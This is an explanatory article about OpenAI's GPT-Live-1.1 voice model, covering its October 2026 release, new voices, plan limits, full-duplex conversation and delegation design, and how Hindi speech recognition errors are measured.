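# GPT-Live-1.1: OpenAI's October 2026 voice model and its 13 new voices

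## What OpenAI released in October 2026 and how to use it

GPT-Live-1.1 is an OpenAI voice model that takes in speech and answers in speech. OpenAI began rolling it out on 15 October 2026 in ChatGPT; in Codex, its coding agent; and in dots, the always-on agents it had launched about two weeks earlier. A smaller version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, came out the same day. OpenAI promised outside developers access "soon".

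Most people will use the model through ChatGPT Voice, the feature for talking with ChatGPT aloud. Its current mode, Live, runs on GPT-Live-1.1 or Quip, depending on the user's plan. The update is fairly modest. GPT-Live-1, the July model it replaces, could already listen and speak at the same time and pass harder questions to another model while it kept talking. For October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list more natural accents across languages, a wider range of short phrases while Live is searching, and a set of new voices. OpenAI gave no figures for these changes, so "more natural" is so far only its own description.

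A selectable voice is the sound a user picks from a menu, with its own accent and manner of speaking. Changing the voice does not change the model underneath. An API (application programming interface) lets a developer's own program use the model, for instance to answer a shop's telephone. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-Live in July.

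### Timeline

- 8 July 2026: GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini arrive in ChatGPT. The launch post is OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026).
- 10 September: GPT-Live-1 becomes available to developers, with OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* as the announcement.
- 23 September: Live gains plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other apps. Voice also comes to Work, the part of ChatGPT that makes documents, presentations and spreadsheets or operates a browser. If a user hangs up before a task in Work is finished, it can continue in text.
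- 15 October: GPT-Live-1.1 and GPT-Live-1.1 Quip replace the July models in ChatGPT Voice.
- 19 November: GPT-Live-1.1 opens to developers in the API.

The last date comes from a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), gives the date as 20 November in Beijing time, which is consistent. The release to developers came five weeks after OpenAI said it would happen "soon". According to 凤凰网, OpenAI also told developers in November that the model recognises letters and digits more reliably and follows instructions better. Its October note to ChatGPT users doesn't include these claims.

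### The 13 voices

OpenAI's October note mentions new voices in Hindi, Japanese, Korean, French, German and Mexican Spanish, and one English voice called Bubbie, but gives no total. The figure 13 comes from an interview with Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer of applications, in Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). The article uses the figure twice, somewhat inconsistently. It first says Raji is adding 13 voices, including Neer and Leher in Hindi. In the next paragraph, it says the company is rolling out 13 voices in seven languages "along with" a Bubbie voice inspired by grandmothers, which makes Bubbie sound like a fourteenth.

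The names help here. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, the help page for the feature, lists these voices as additions for Live:

| Language, as OpenAI labels it | Voices | In the 15 October note? |
|---|---|---|
| French | Aube, Rivage | Yes |
| German | Sonna, Miko | Yes |
| Hindi | Leher, Neer | Yes |
| Japanese | Himari, Rindō | Yes |
| Korean | Haetsal, Hanul | Yes |
| Mexican Spanish | Tinta, Arrullo | Yes |
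| English | Bubbie | Yes |
| Brazil | Viola, Rio | No |

Bubbie is probably one of the 13 new voices. Six languages with two voices each make 12, and Bubbie makes 13, with English as the seventh language. If Bubbie were in addition to the 13, there would have to be seven languages without English. Adding the two Brazilian voices brings the count to seven languages, but also to 14 voices before Bubbie, which is one too many.

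This comes from arithmetic, not from a statement by OpenAI, and it doesn't account for Viola and Rio. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* already listed both in its version of 30 October, two weeks after the release. OpenAI wrote that the new voices "include" the ones it named, so the two Brazilian voices could have arrived on the same day, which would make the total 15. They could equally have come a little before or after.

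Live also offers the nine voices that ChatGPT had before: Arbor, Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper, Maple, Sol, Spruce and Vale. OpenAI remastered all nine for GPT-Live in July, so they may sound slightly different than they did in older modes. With the 15 in the table, the menu can include 24 voices.

Users can choose a voice by opening Settings > Voice and selecting Voice. On a phone, they are also prompted to choose one when they start their first Voice conversation. They can change voices mid-conversation, but ChatGPT then starts a new voice call within the same chat. OpenAI warns that the available voices may vary by region and account, so some users may not find Leher or Bubbie.

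The language setting, under Settings > Voice > Language, is separate from the choice of voice. Selecting Hindi there, for example, is meant to help ChatGPT understand a Hindi speaker when Voice detects the wrong language, whereas selecting a Hindi voice changes what the user hears. Users can also ask for a reply in another language during the conversation.

Asking Live is also the only way to change its tone or pace. ChatGPT's preset personalities do not apply to Live, and it has no exact control for playback speed.

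### Which plan gets which model

The full GPT-Live-1.1 starts at the Plus plan. Free users and subscribers to Go, the cheaper paid plan, get Quip.

Go subscribers had the full model in July but lost it before version 1.1 came out. On 9 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, OpenAI replaced their access to GPT-Live-1 with up to three hours a day of GPT-Live-1 mini. In October they moved from the old small model to the new small model. A Go subscriber who compares Live in August with Live in November is comparing a full model with a small one, so any difference may have little to do with the update.

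| Plan | Model | Allowance in ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Quip | Limited; OpenAI may change it |
| Go | Quip | 3 hours |
| Plus | GPT-Live-1.1 | 3 hours |
| Pro, $100 a month | GPT-Live-1.1 | 15 hours |
| Pro, $200 a month | GPT-Live-1.1 | Unlimited, subject to guardrails against abuse |
| Business Standard | GPT-Live-1.1 | 3 hours, then 1.25 credits per minute |
| Business Premium | GPT-Live-1.1 | 15 hours, then 1.25 credits per minute |
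| K-12 Teachers | GPT-Live-1.1 | 3 hours |
| Older Enterprise and Edu plans | GPT-Live-1.1 | 3 hours |

OpenAI lists no free allowance for Enterprise, Edu and Clinicians customers on credit-based pricing, who pay 1.25 credits a minute, or 75 credits an hour. Enterprise customers who pay by usage in dollars pay $0.05 a minute, or $3 an hour. OpenAI's list has no row for Pro 500, the $500 plan it introduced on 29 September.

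Voice hours are counted over a rolling 24-hour period. A Plus subscriber who talks from nine until noon uses up the allowance, which starts to come back at nine the next morning, not at midnight. Until September, OpenAI switched Plus and Pro users who reached the limit to the mini model, and they could keep talking. Reaching the limit can now end the voice conversation, although the user can continue in text. Voice in Work uses the same hours, and the tasks also count towards the user's normal Work allowance. Voice in the desktop app has its own prices and limits.

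Since 9 September, users have been able to choose which model Live uses for searches and harder questions, and how much effort that model applies, with the same controls as in text chat. The choices at the time were GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and the options depend on the plan. Two Plus subscribers with the same voice model can get answers of different quality if they choose different settings. Older guides may mention separate Instant, Medium and High levels for Voice, which OpenAI dropped in the same update.

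### Holding a conversation

On a phone, the user selects the Voice icon in the message bar, allows the app to use the microphone and starts speaking. On the web, the Start Voice button is to the right of the dictation microphone. Dictation turns a recording into text that the user can edit before sending, while Voice starts a spoken conversation.

During a Live conversation, the user can type or attach an image, and ChatGPT can answer aloud in the same chat. Its replies appear as text while it speaks. After the call, ChatGPT adds a transcript to the chat, but OpenAI cautions that it is not a verbatim record and is less accurate when people talk over each other or the room is noisy. Anyone who needs the exact wording of an interview or agreement will need a separate recording.

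Plugins can't always be used hands-free. If an action needs the user's approval, ChatGPT shows the request on screen, and on web and mobile the user has to approve or decline it there, not by voice. Someone who is cooking can ask Live to look something up in a connected app, but may have to touch the screen before it can change anything.

OpenAI designed Live mainly for one person at a time. With several people in the room, it may respond to remarks meant for each other. Background noise and long pauses can also make it interrupt or stop. OpenAI suggests using headphones, moving to a quieter place or, on an iPhone, turning on Voice Isolation in Control Center. OpenAI also suggests telling Live at the start to wait until the user asks for a response, though it says Live may still respond after a long pause.

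OpenAI keeps audio clips from Live conversations for 30 days, together with the transcript. It does not train models on the clips unless the user chooses to share them. It may train on transcripts if "Improve the model for everyone" is on, depending on the plan and settings. Both choices are under Settings > Data controls. Deleting a chat also deletes its clips within 30 days, unless OpenAI keeps them for security, safety or legal reasons, or the user had already shared them and OpenAI had separated them from the account. Archiving a chat does not delete the chat or its clips.

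### The end of Standard and Advanced Voice

Live still shares the settings menu with two older modes. Standard, from 2023, is a cascaded voice system in which one model turns speech into text, a second writes a reply and a third reads it aloud. Advanced, from 2024, is a turn-based voice model, which works with sound directly but waits for the speaker to finish. OpenAI announced on 10 November that it will withdraw both on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026).

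Most users of these modes need to do nothing, because ChatGPT will move them to Live automatically on the day. Their old voice conversations will stay in their history, and they can reopen them and continue them with Live. Anyone who wants to avoid being switched in the middle of something can already select Live under Settings > Voice.

Standard users who move to Live lose some privacy. OpenAI deletes Standard audio as soon as it has transcribed it, unless the user has agreed to share recordings for training, but it stores Live audio clips for 30 days. Live has no equivalent to Standard's immediate deletion, and the nearest substitute is deleting the chat.

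According to OpenAI's help page, Live still could not take live video or a shared screen on 30 November, limits that *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* had noted in July. Advanced will therefore stay in the background. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, reports that it will keep handling video and screen sharing until Live can, and that OpenAI has given no date. Subscribers will still be able to point their phone's camera at a broken appliance and ask for help, but not yet with GPT-Live-1.1.

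Some corporate customers will switch later, including those who work under FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services, according to InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026). InternetUA also reports that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions, will lose Advanced on 11 December. According to the headline of 日本時事新聞's *ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了 音声は新モデルへ自動で切り替え* (2026), custom GPTs themselves will end that day. Either way, anyone who talks to a custom GPT through Advanced should expect to lose that option, and would be wise to save a copy of the GPT's instructions beforehand.

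OpenAI justifies withdrawing the older modes by saying that voice use has nearly doubled since July and that almost everyone who uses voice in ChatGPT now uses GPT-Live. Sunny K S, in *ChatGPT Is Killing Two Voice Modes. Why Is It Betting on Live?*, points out that the company did not specify whether "usage" meant people, minutes or conversations. Live was also the default for most of this period, so its share shows that few people looked for the older modes, but not necessarily that they preferred Live.

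Those few may care a good deal. OpenAI first planned to retire Standard on 9 September 2025, but dropped the plan a day after that deadline because of complaints. One user in TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* had talked to Standard's Cove for over a year and valued it as "calm, neutral, consistent", while Advanced seemed over-acted. Live still offers Cove in a remastered form. This time the retirement date has held so far, and on 30 November 日本時事新聞 was still reporting it as 11 December.

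## How GPT-Live listens, speaks and hands work to another model

OpenAI has built ChatGPT's voice feature in three different ways since 2023. Each new design fixed the main problem with the previous one but introduced new problems.

### From a chain of models to a single one

Standard, the first ChatGPT Voice, passes each exchange through three models in a row. The advantage of this cascaded design is that almost any language model can write the replies, including the best one available. For its July launch post, OpenAI recorded a demonstration of Standard in which GPT-5.5 Instant, a current model at the time, wrote the replies.

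The handovers between models lose the speaker's tone, because the language model gets only the words. If someone says "I'm fine" in a voice that makes it obvious they aren't, the transcript still reads "I'm fine". The delays also add up, because each model needs the output of the one before it.

OpenAI launched Advanced Voice Mode in the summer of 2024, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. Its single turn-based model made replies faster and conversation smoother. But that model had to handle both listening and reasoning, and OpenAI could no longer simply swap in a newer text model.

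By 2026 this had become a serious drawback. Users could have a newer model in Standard or a more fluid conversation in Advanced, but not both. Simon Willison, a programmer who had early access to GPT-Live, had mostly given up on voice mode by then because its model dated from the GPT-4o era and had no knowledge past some time in 2024. OpenAI's executives also acknowledged the limitation, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*.

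### Why silence is a poor signal

A turn-based model has to detect when the user's turn is over, and Advanced used silence to do this. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes a similar default in Realtime, the company's earlier voice service for developers. That default uses voice activity detection, which distinguishes speech from other sound, to determine when the user has started or stopped speaking and when the model should reply.

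Suppose the detector ends a turn after 0.6 seconds of silence (an invented figure). A user says "Remind me to call", pauses for a second to remember whom, and then says "the dentist". The model starts asking who to call after 0.6 seconds and talks over the answer.

Raising the limit to 1.5 seconds fixes this case, but then every reply starts at least 1.5 seconds late, even after a simple "yes". And some people will pause for two seconds. No setting works for everyone, because the detector measures how long the silence has lasted, not whether the person has finished, even when the words clearly show that more is coming, as in "Remind me to call".

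Background noise can also set off the detector. These problems probably most affect people who are thinking aloud or speaking a language they are still learning, because they pause mid-sentence.

There is some evidence from language lessons that the newer design helps. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the language-tutoring company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than its previous turn-based systems. This is a customer's early result, and it concerns the July model. The product announcement doesn't give the number of learners or lessons, so the result is decent evidence that interruptions fell but weaker evidence that they fell by almost 80%.

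### Listening and speaking at once

GPT-Live is full-duplex, which means that it can listen and speak at the same time, as two people on a telephone can and two people with walkie-talkies can't. Instead of waiting for a complete message, it runs a loop:

1. A small piece of sound arrives from the microphone. It may contain speech, a cough or nothing at all.
2. The model processes it together with the conversation so far, including the model's own speech.
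3. The model chooses what to do next: speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool.
4. It produces the next small piece of its own audio, which may be silence.
5. The next piece of sound arrives, and the loop starts again.

OpenAI says GPT-Live makes these choices "many times per second" but doesn't give a number. Outside developers can see the continuous output. LiveKit, whose software connects voice models to apps, receives an unbroken stream of audio from GPT-Live-1 and has to use its loudness to work out where each turn begins and ends.

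The loop lets the model recover quickly when it wrongly guesses that the user has finished speaking. If it starts replying after "Remind me to call" and then hears "the dentist", it can stop within the same sentence. It can also use more than the length of a silence to judge whether the user has finished.

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* argues that a full-duplex model doesn't need to guess when a turn has ended. That seems too strong, because the model still has to judge whether someone has finished, although it judges more often and can change course. Even after the October update, OpenAI lists long pauses among the things that can make Live interrupt.

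Listening while speaking also makes backchannels possible. These are short sounds or words, such as "mhmm", that show a listener is following. They have to come while the other person is still talking, so a model that waits for its turn can't produce them in time.

Users make these sounds too. If someone says "mhmm" during a long explanation, the model should carry on, but "no, wait" should make it stop. A sample prompt in *Prompting GPT-Live*, OpenAI's guide for developers, states this difference. Another, for an encouraging coach, calls for eight to twelve little reactions in half a minute. The right amount evidently depends on the job, since the guide also has a prompt for none.

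Backchannels can go badly wrong. During the preview, GPT-Live kept interrupting Willison to laugh at remarks that weren't jokes, one of which seems to have been a question about where owls go before dusk. Willison found the laughter "rude and condescending" and reported it, and it later became less frequent. A turn-based model can be irritating in other ways, but it can't laugh while the user is speaking.

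Live translation is a more practical use of the same ability. GPT-Live can start translating a phrase while the speaker is saying the next one. An interpreter who waits for each speech to end doubles the length of a meeting.

In exchange, developers lose some control. With GPT-Live-1, LiveKit's software can stop playing the model's speech to the user, but it can't stop the model from generating it. Developers can prompt the model to yield when someone interrupts, but OpenAI warns that it may keep talking briefly.

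The model also doesn't reliably read a script word for word. For apps that need exact wording, LiveKit recommends a cascaded system, the oldest of the three designs. A bank that has to read out a legal notice, for example, may want to use one or play a recording.

### How other teams have built full-duplex models

OpenAI has not published GPT-Live's architecture, size or training data. Other teams have published more about similar models, and their work shows at least one way to build one.

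The best-known early example is Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024 and billed as the first real-time full-duplex spoken language model. Moshi handles two streams of audio at once, one for the user and one for itself, in frames of 80 milliseconds. In each frame, a codec (a program that compresses sound into a short series of codes) encodes what the user is saying, and the model predicts the codes for its own next bit of audio. It also predicts the text of what it is about to say, which helps keep its speech coherent.

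Moshi can predict silence as well as speech, so it needs no separate detector for the end of a turn. At this rate, a 15-second conversation contains about 188 frames, and the model could start or stop speaking in any of them.

Nvidia built PersonaPlex on Moshi and released it with downloadable weights in January 2026, so the approach is still in use. Separating conversation from thought also has precedents. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni has a "thinker" that generates text and a "talker" that generates speech, but Alibaba trained them as one system. Thinking Machines Lab's TML-Interaction-Small is closer to GPT-Live because it pairs a model that handles the conversation with another that reasons in the background.

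Other developers built these systems, and GPT-Live may work quite differently inside. But the systems show that known techniques are enough to produce its behaviour.

### What happens when GPT-Live delegates

Full-duplex makes GPT-Live better at conversation, but not at answering physics questions or looking up train times. GPT-Live delegates searches, hard questions and actions to another model, called the backing model, while it keeps talking.

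GPT-Live-1 needed a second model's help with hard questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the company's July voice models did less well than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence. Without delegation, they had no broad access to tools and couldn't run code. A good answer to a hard question therefore depends on the voice model identifying the question as hard.

LiveKit warns developers that, without clear instructions, GPT-Live-1 may delegate small talk to another model or try to answer a question it has no information about. Delegating small talk wastes a few seconds, but an invented answer is worse because it comes quickly and sounds as confident as a correct one. When a fact matters, it makes sense to ask Live explicitly to search for it.

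OpenAI's developer documentation has the clearest description of what happens next. It covers GPT-Live-1 in other companies' apps, so ChatGPT's setup may differ in places.

OpenAI offers two arrangements for handing work to a backing model. In one, OpenAI runs the backing model and passes it the conversation's context. In the other, the developer runs the backing model, and GPT-Live-1 sends only a request for help, with an identifier and a time but no summary of the task. The app has to supply the rest. *OpenAI GPT-Live*, the manual for another company's voice software, Pipecat, describes one way to do this. Pipecat sends the transcript since the previous handoff, and the backing model infers the user's request from it.

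Transcripts bring back one of the problems of the cascaded system. If a user asks about hotels in Graz, Austria, and the transcript contains "Grasse", a town in France, the backing model may search for hotels in the wrong country. It has only the text, so it can't check the recording.

While GPT-Live waits for another model, it can keep talking, take in new details and have several tasks running in the background. GPT-Live-1 delegates a task by generating a special marker that the user doesn't hear. If it says "I'm checking that" without generating the marker, the task doesn't start.

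The other model returns its result as text, and the voice model rephrases it. This sounds more natural than reading out a search result, but the voice model can drop a condition or garble a number. An app can also give the voice model information to hold until the user asks for it.

According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, the voice model may respond before it has used all of a new update. Developers also can't assume that the user heard an answer just because the backing model finished it.

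Interrupting GPT-Live stops its speech but not the work it has delegated. Users often want that work to continue, such as when they add "and somewhere with parking" during a restaurant search, but are less likely to want it to if they have changed their minds. OpenAI lets each app decide whether to finish or cancel the task.

### Which model does the delegated work

In July the backing model was GPT-5.5, and users of the full GPT-Live-1 could choose from three settings. Instant used GPT-5.5 Instant. Medium and High used GPT-5.5 Thinking with medium and high reasoning effort, which is roughly how much work the model does before answering. GPT-Live-1 mini always used GPT-5.5 Instant.

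The names were a little misleading because they sounded like voice settings. The options changed which model answered hard questions and how long that model thought. The same model still did the listening and speaking, so choosing High did not fix interruptions.

The text-chat controls replaced these settings in September, and OpenAI has not named the backing model for GPT-Live-1.1. The most likely candidates are GPT-6 Sol for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise and GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go. OpenAI began moving text chat to these two models on 7 October, eight days before the voice update, keeping GPT-6 Astra for the Pro reasoning option. If Voice still followed the text controls, it moved too, but the announcement didn't mention Voice, so this is an inference.

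The uncertainty complicates comparing Live in July with Live in October, because OpenAI changed both the voice model and the choice of backing models in between. If Live now gives a better answer about tax law, the backing model may well be the reason. Accent, pauses and interruptions are better evidence about GPT-Live-1.1 itself.

### Why Live keeps saying that it is checking

A search takes time, and a user who hears silence during a voice call can't tell whether the model is working, the model has misheard, or the connection has dropped. The model can use a progress phrase, such as "checking" or "let me look that up", to show that it is working.

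Hearing a phrase like "let me check" once is useful, but the repetitions add up quickly. In apps where the developer runs the backing model, a delegation normally triggers a request for a spoken acknowledgment, unless the app cancels that request in time. The voice model may also say something unprompted. A user who asks five questions that each need a search can easily hear five versions of "let me check", and more after corrections. If the model looks up something it already found in a previous search, the user hears another, unnecessary acknowledgment.

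The day after the July model launched, the Chinese technology site TMTPost published an article headlined *OpenAI的新语音模型，先把用户烦到了* (roughly, "OpenAI's new voice model has started by annoying users"). Its subtitle said that a voice assistant must also learn to shut up.

OpenAI's advice to developers suggests it knows about the problem. One sample prompt has a coding assistant say "Okay, looking it up" and then stay silent until the result arrives. Another, for a chattier assistant, tells it not to repeat acknowledgments or give generic thanks for waiting. When OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to developers in September, it advertised that the model could handle silence without "narrating every step out loud".

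GPT-Live-1.1 has a wider range of phrases for announcing a search, but OpenAI doesn't say that it will use them less often. The change should help people who were tired of hearing the same word, though anyone who would rather hear nothing until the answer is ready may still hear just as many announcements. They can ask Live to search quietly, but no setting guarantees this.

### Fifteen seconds of conversation

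The table below shows how an exchange goes when it goes well. The exchange and its timings are invented. A caller asks when a museum closes on Saturday, then changes their mind and asks about Sunday.

| Second | What the caller hears or says | What happens in the background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The caller starts asking what time the museum closes | Nothing |
| 2 | The caller pauses to think, and GPT-Live waits | Nothing |
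| 3 | The caller adds "on Saturday" | GPT-Live delegates a search for Saturday |
| 4 | GPT-Live says it will check | The Saturday search runs |
| 5 | Silence | The Saturday search runs |
| 6 | GPT-Live begins a remark about the museum's website | The Saturday search runs |
| 7 | The caller talks over it: "No, sorry, Sunday" | The Saturday search runs |
| 8 | GPT-Live breaks off | GPT-Live delegates a search for Sunday, while the first search continues |
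| 9 | GPT-Live confirms that the caller means Sunday | Both searches run |
| 10 | Silence | Both searches run |
| 11 | Silence | The Saturday result arrives: six o'clock |
| 12 | GPT-Live doesn't mention the Saturday result | The Sunday search runs |
| 13 | Silence | The Sunday result arrives: four o'clock |
| 14–15 | GPT-Live says that the museum closes at four on Sunday | Nothing |

A turn-based model with a short silence limit could have answered at second 2, before the user had finished the question. GPT-Live is more likely to make a mistake later.

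The riskiest moment is second 11, when the voice model could treat the first result as the answer and say, "It closes at six." That correctly answers the question the caller has abandoned, so it doesn't sound wrong, but a caller who turns up at five on Sunday will find the museum shut. If GPT-Live then receives the second result and says, "It closes at four," the caller has two answers and no way to tell which is right.

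In its guide to delegation, OpenAI tells developers to track the current version of each request and ignore results for older ones. In its example, a user changes Friday to Thursday. The app has to ignore the Friday results because the correction doesn't cancel the original search. OpenAI has not explained how ChatGPT itself handles late results.

Instead of discarding the Saturday result, an app could pass it to the voice model as silent background, labelled as Saturday's closing time. If the caller then asked "And what about Saturday?", GPT-Live could answer at once, without another search or progress phrase.

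Errors at second 8 can be harder to notice. GPT-Live may say "Sunday, okay" but fail to delegate the new search, so the conversation sounds normal while the only result on its way is for the wrong day. Or it may delegate correctly but keep talking about the website for a moment, so the caller repeats the correction and perhaps sets off a third search.

The interrupted remark at second 6 can also cause confusion. If an app cuts off playback, the whole remark stays in GPT-Live-1's record of the conversation, including the part the caller never heard. LiveKit warns that the model may later refer to that part. It might say "as I mentioned" about something the caller is hearing for the first time.

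A mix-up over closing times leads to a wasted trip at worst. If the caller had asked for tickets instead, the first task might have bought them for Saturday and the second for Sunday. Saying "stop" would have silenced GPT-Live without cancelling either purchase. For actions that require approval, ChatGPT's on-screen approval step gives the user a chance to catch the mistake.

Callers can also lower the risk of a misunderstanding when they make a correction. "What time does the museum close on Sunday?" is safer than "No, Sunday" because it gives the backing model a complete question even if the transcript has lost the earlier context. If the answer doesn't name a day, callers can ask which day it is for.

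## Making voice work in Hindi and for users in India

OpenAI is exploring a distinct version of its products for India, where much of its growth is coming from. Vijaye Raji, its chief technology officer of applications, described the idea in an interview in Bengaluru that Business Standard published on 16 October 2026, the day after GPT-Live-1.1 came out. OpenAI is studying how people in India use ChatGPT. Raji said they tend to use audio first and mix Hindi and English in the same session.

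### What has shipped and what is still an idea

Raji's remarks cover finished products, plans and early discussions, which are easy to run together.

| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Released | Two Hindi voices for Live; the Go plan, which OpenAI launched in India before other countries |
| Released, but without figures | Better pronunciation and better understanding of mixed-language speech in GPT-Live-1.1 |
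| Planned, without a date | Voice in India's major languages, starting with the most widely used |
| Under discussion | A version of OpenAI's products for India, with a focus on voice, weak connections and Android |

Karan MV, who helps lead developer experience at OpenAI, said the update lets people have natural, two-way voice conversations in Hindi. Live could already speak Hindi in July, so the new claim is that these conversations are natural.

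Raji said that twice as many people in India use ChatGPT as a year earlier, but gave no figures in the interview for either year or for how many of these people talk to ChatGPT aloud. OpenAI said in July that more than 150 million people worldwide used features like Voice and Dictation each week, and Raji said that all its products together reach more than 1.2 billion people a week. These figures suggest that very roughly one user in eight speaks to ChatGPT, although they are three months apart and count different things.

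These figures all come from OpenAI, and none of them shows that people in India use audio more than people elsewhere. The worldwide voice figure also includes people who only dictate to ChatGPT and never use GPT-Live.

Weak connections are a bigger problem for voice than for text. A typed answer can arrive three seconds late without much harm, but in a Live call, a gap in the sound could easily seem like the user pausing to think. OpenAI's advice for noisy rooms includes Voice Isolation, an iPhone feature, while most phones in India run Android.

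Price may matter more than either. Raji wants ChatGPT to be affordable in India and said that advertising can help pay for the free tier. But the free tier and Go come with Quip, which means many people in India may never hear the full GPT-Live-1.1.

Raji mentioned JioHotstar as an example of what Indian companies build. The streaming service uses voice AI to answer questions about particular overs in a cricket match. This isn't evidence about GPT-Live-1.1, which OpenAI opened to developers a month after the interview.

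According to Raji, how fast voice reaches other Indian languages will depend on training data. OpenAI works with companies, some of them in India, that supply properly licensed data. Recordings and tests are scarce for many of the country's languages. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), which describes a speech recognition system for India, covers 44 languages that have no other public benchmark and no competing system. The "major" languages on OpenAI's list are unlikely to be among those 44, but OpenAI may still launch voice in them before there is good evidence that it works.

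### Where a Hindi conversation can go wrong

A user might say to Live, "Kal meeting ko thoda postpone kar do please," which means "Please postpone tomorrow's meeting a little." Three of the eight words are English. Live has to get several things right to respond well, and it can get any one of them wrong even when it gets the others right.

The model first has to recognise the words in the speaker's accent. "Kal" sounds a bit like the English "call", and a system that predicts more English after "meeting" may well choose the wrong word. Even if the model recognises "kal", it still has to work out whether the word means "tomorrow" or "yesterday". Here, "postpone" shows which one is meant.

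The model also has to follow switches between languages within a sentence. In "postpone kar do", the English verb is used with Hindi grammar, and there is no pause before it. A system that assumes one language for the whole sentence can drop words from the other or mistake them for similar-sounding words.

Then the reply has to be in the right language and register. "Baithak sthagit kar di gayi hai" is correct Hindi for "the meeting has been postponed", but it sounds like an official notice. Most people who ask in a mix of Hindi and English would expect to hear "meeting" and "postpone" in the answer. Hindi also has three words for "you", from the intimate "tu" to the polite "aap", and the wrong one can sound rude. In many sentences the verb also shows the speaker's gender. "I'll do it" is "kar doonga" for a man and "kar doongi" for a woman, and a voice that switches between the two will sound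 odd however good its accent is.

Pronunciation also matters, because a Hindi sentence can contain a Tamil place name, an English brand and a price in lakhs (one lakh is 100,000). The model has to say "WhatsApp" as people in India say it, and read ₹1,50,000 as one and a half lakh without misreading the commas.

A voice model can understand many more languages than it speaks. GPT-Realtime-Translate, a translation model that OpenAI announced in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), takes in speech in more than 70 languages but speaks only 13. Raji says that GPT-Live-1.1 understands mixed-language speech better, but users can't infer from this which language it will answer in.

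### Accent and fluency since July

At the July launch, OpenAI wrote that GPT-Live might have "a non-native accent or gaps in fluency" in certain languages. It said it had optimised the model for some of the most popular languages in ChatGPT but didn't name them.

Hindi seems to have been one of the weaker languages. eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained* says the assistant "reportedly" had a heavy American accent and used stilted, "bookish" phrases during a live demonstration of Hindi translation. This was only one demonstration, but it matches both parts of OpenAI's warning.

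OpenAI's claims for version 1.1 are mostly about accent and pronunciation. In its October note, the company promises more natural accents, Raji spoke of improved pronunciation, and the new voices are intended to sound more local. None of these claims specifically addresses word choice, so Live could still use a formal word like "sthagit" even if its accent improves.

Using Cove both times is a fairer way to compare how the July and October models speak Hindi. A user who switches from Cove to Leher changes both the model and the voice, and Leher may sound much better because OpenAI made it for Hindi. Staying with Cove shows less, though, about how good Live can now sound.

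### How to count recognition errors

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate:

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing one and an insertion is an extra one. The "words spoken" come from a human transcript, called the reference. Here is the meeting request with two mistakes:

| Spoken | kal | meeting | ko | thoda | postpone | kar | do | please |
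|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | call | meeting | ko | (missing) | postpone | kar | do | please |
| Error | Substitution | | | Deletion | | | | |

Two errors in eight words give 2/8, or 25%. The formula weights both errors equally, although they do different amounts of damage. Losing "thoda" removes "a little" from the request, but losing "kal" removes the day, so a backing model that works from the transcript may move the wrong meeting.

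Now suppose the system also writes "meeting" in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, as मीटिंग, while the reference has it in Latin letters. A simple program counts a third error and reports 3/8, or 37.5%, even though the system recognized the word correctly. A transcript with all three English words in Devanagari and no real mistakes would also score 37.5%.

Transcribers of Indian languages often spell the same word in different but acceptable ways. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) had experienced transcribers correct a speech model's output in 22 languages. The corrected transcripts differed from the original human ones by 20.4% on average, mainly because the transcribers had kept acceptable spellings that didn't match the originals. Some recordings were also ambiguous, and some of the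 original transcripts had mistakes.

The team then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to list acceptable alternatives for the words in each transcript, and 61 native speakers checked the lists. A system's word counted as correct if it matched any listed alternative. This cut the average Hindi error rate of six systems by 5.8 points. Hindi spelling is fairly standard, so the researchers attributed the drop to loanwords such as "meeting".

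The change also affected comparisons between models. Under the ordinary count, Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors on 19.5% of Hindi words, against 13.2% for Canary, an open model that the team had trained further on Indian speech. Allowing alternative spellings lowered the figures to 11.6% and 8.9%, which cut Canary's lead by more than half.

A Hindi error rate therefore means little without the rules used to count errors. A system with a 12% error rate under lenient rules may be worse than one with a 15% rate under strict rules.

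### What recent tests found on Hindi

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) applies the spelling-aware method to a much larger set of recordings, in which pairs of people talk without a script about everyday topics over a phone-style link. The full benchmark has 536 hours of speech in 15 languages, including about 47 hours of Hindi from 4,270 speakers in 306 districts. The researchers keep most of the benchmark private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

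For *Vaani Benchmark V1.0*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to 1,062 people from 102 districts and recorded their descriptions. Three people independently transcribed each recording. Only 0.6% of the recordings got three identical transcripts, and about three-quarters still had three different ones after the team removed punctuation and markings. In the team's most lenient count, a word was wrong only if it matched none of the three transcripts.

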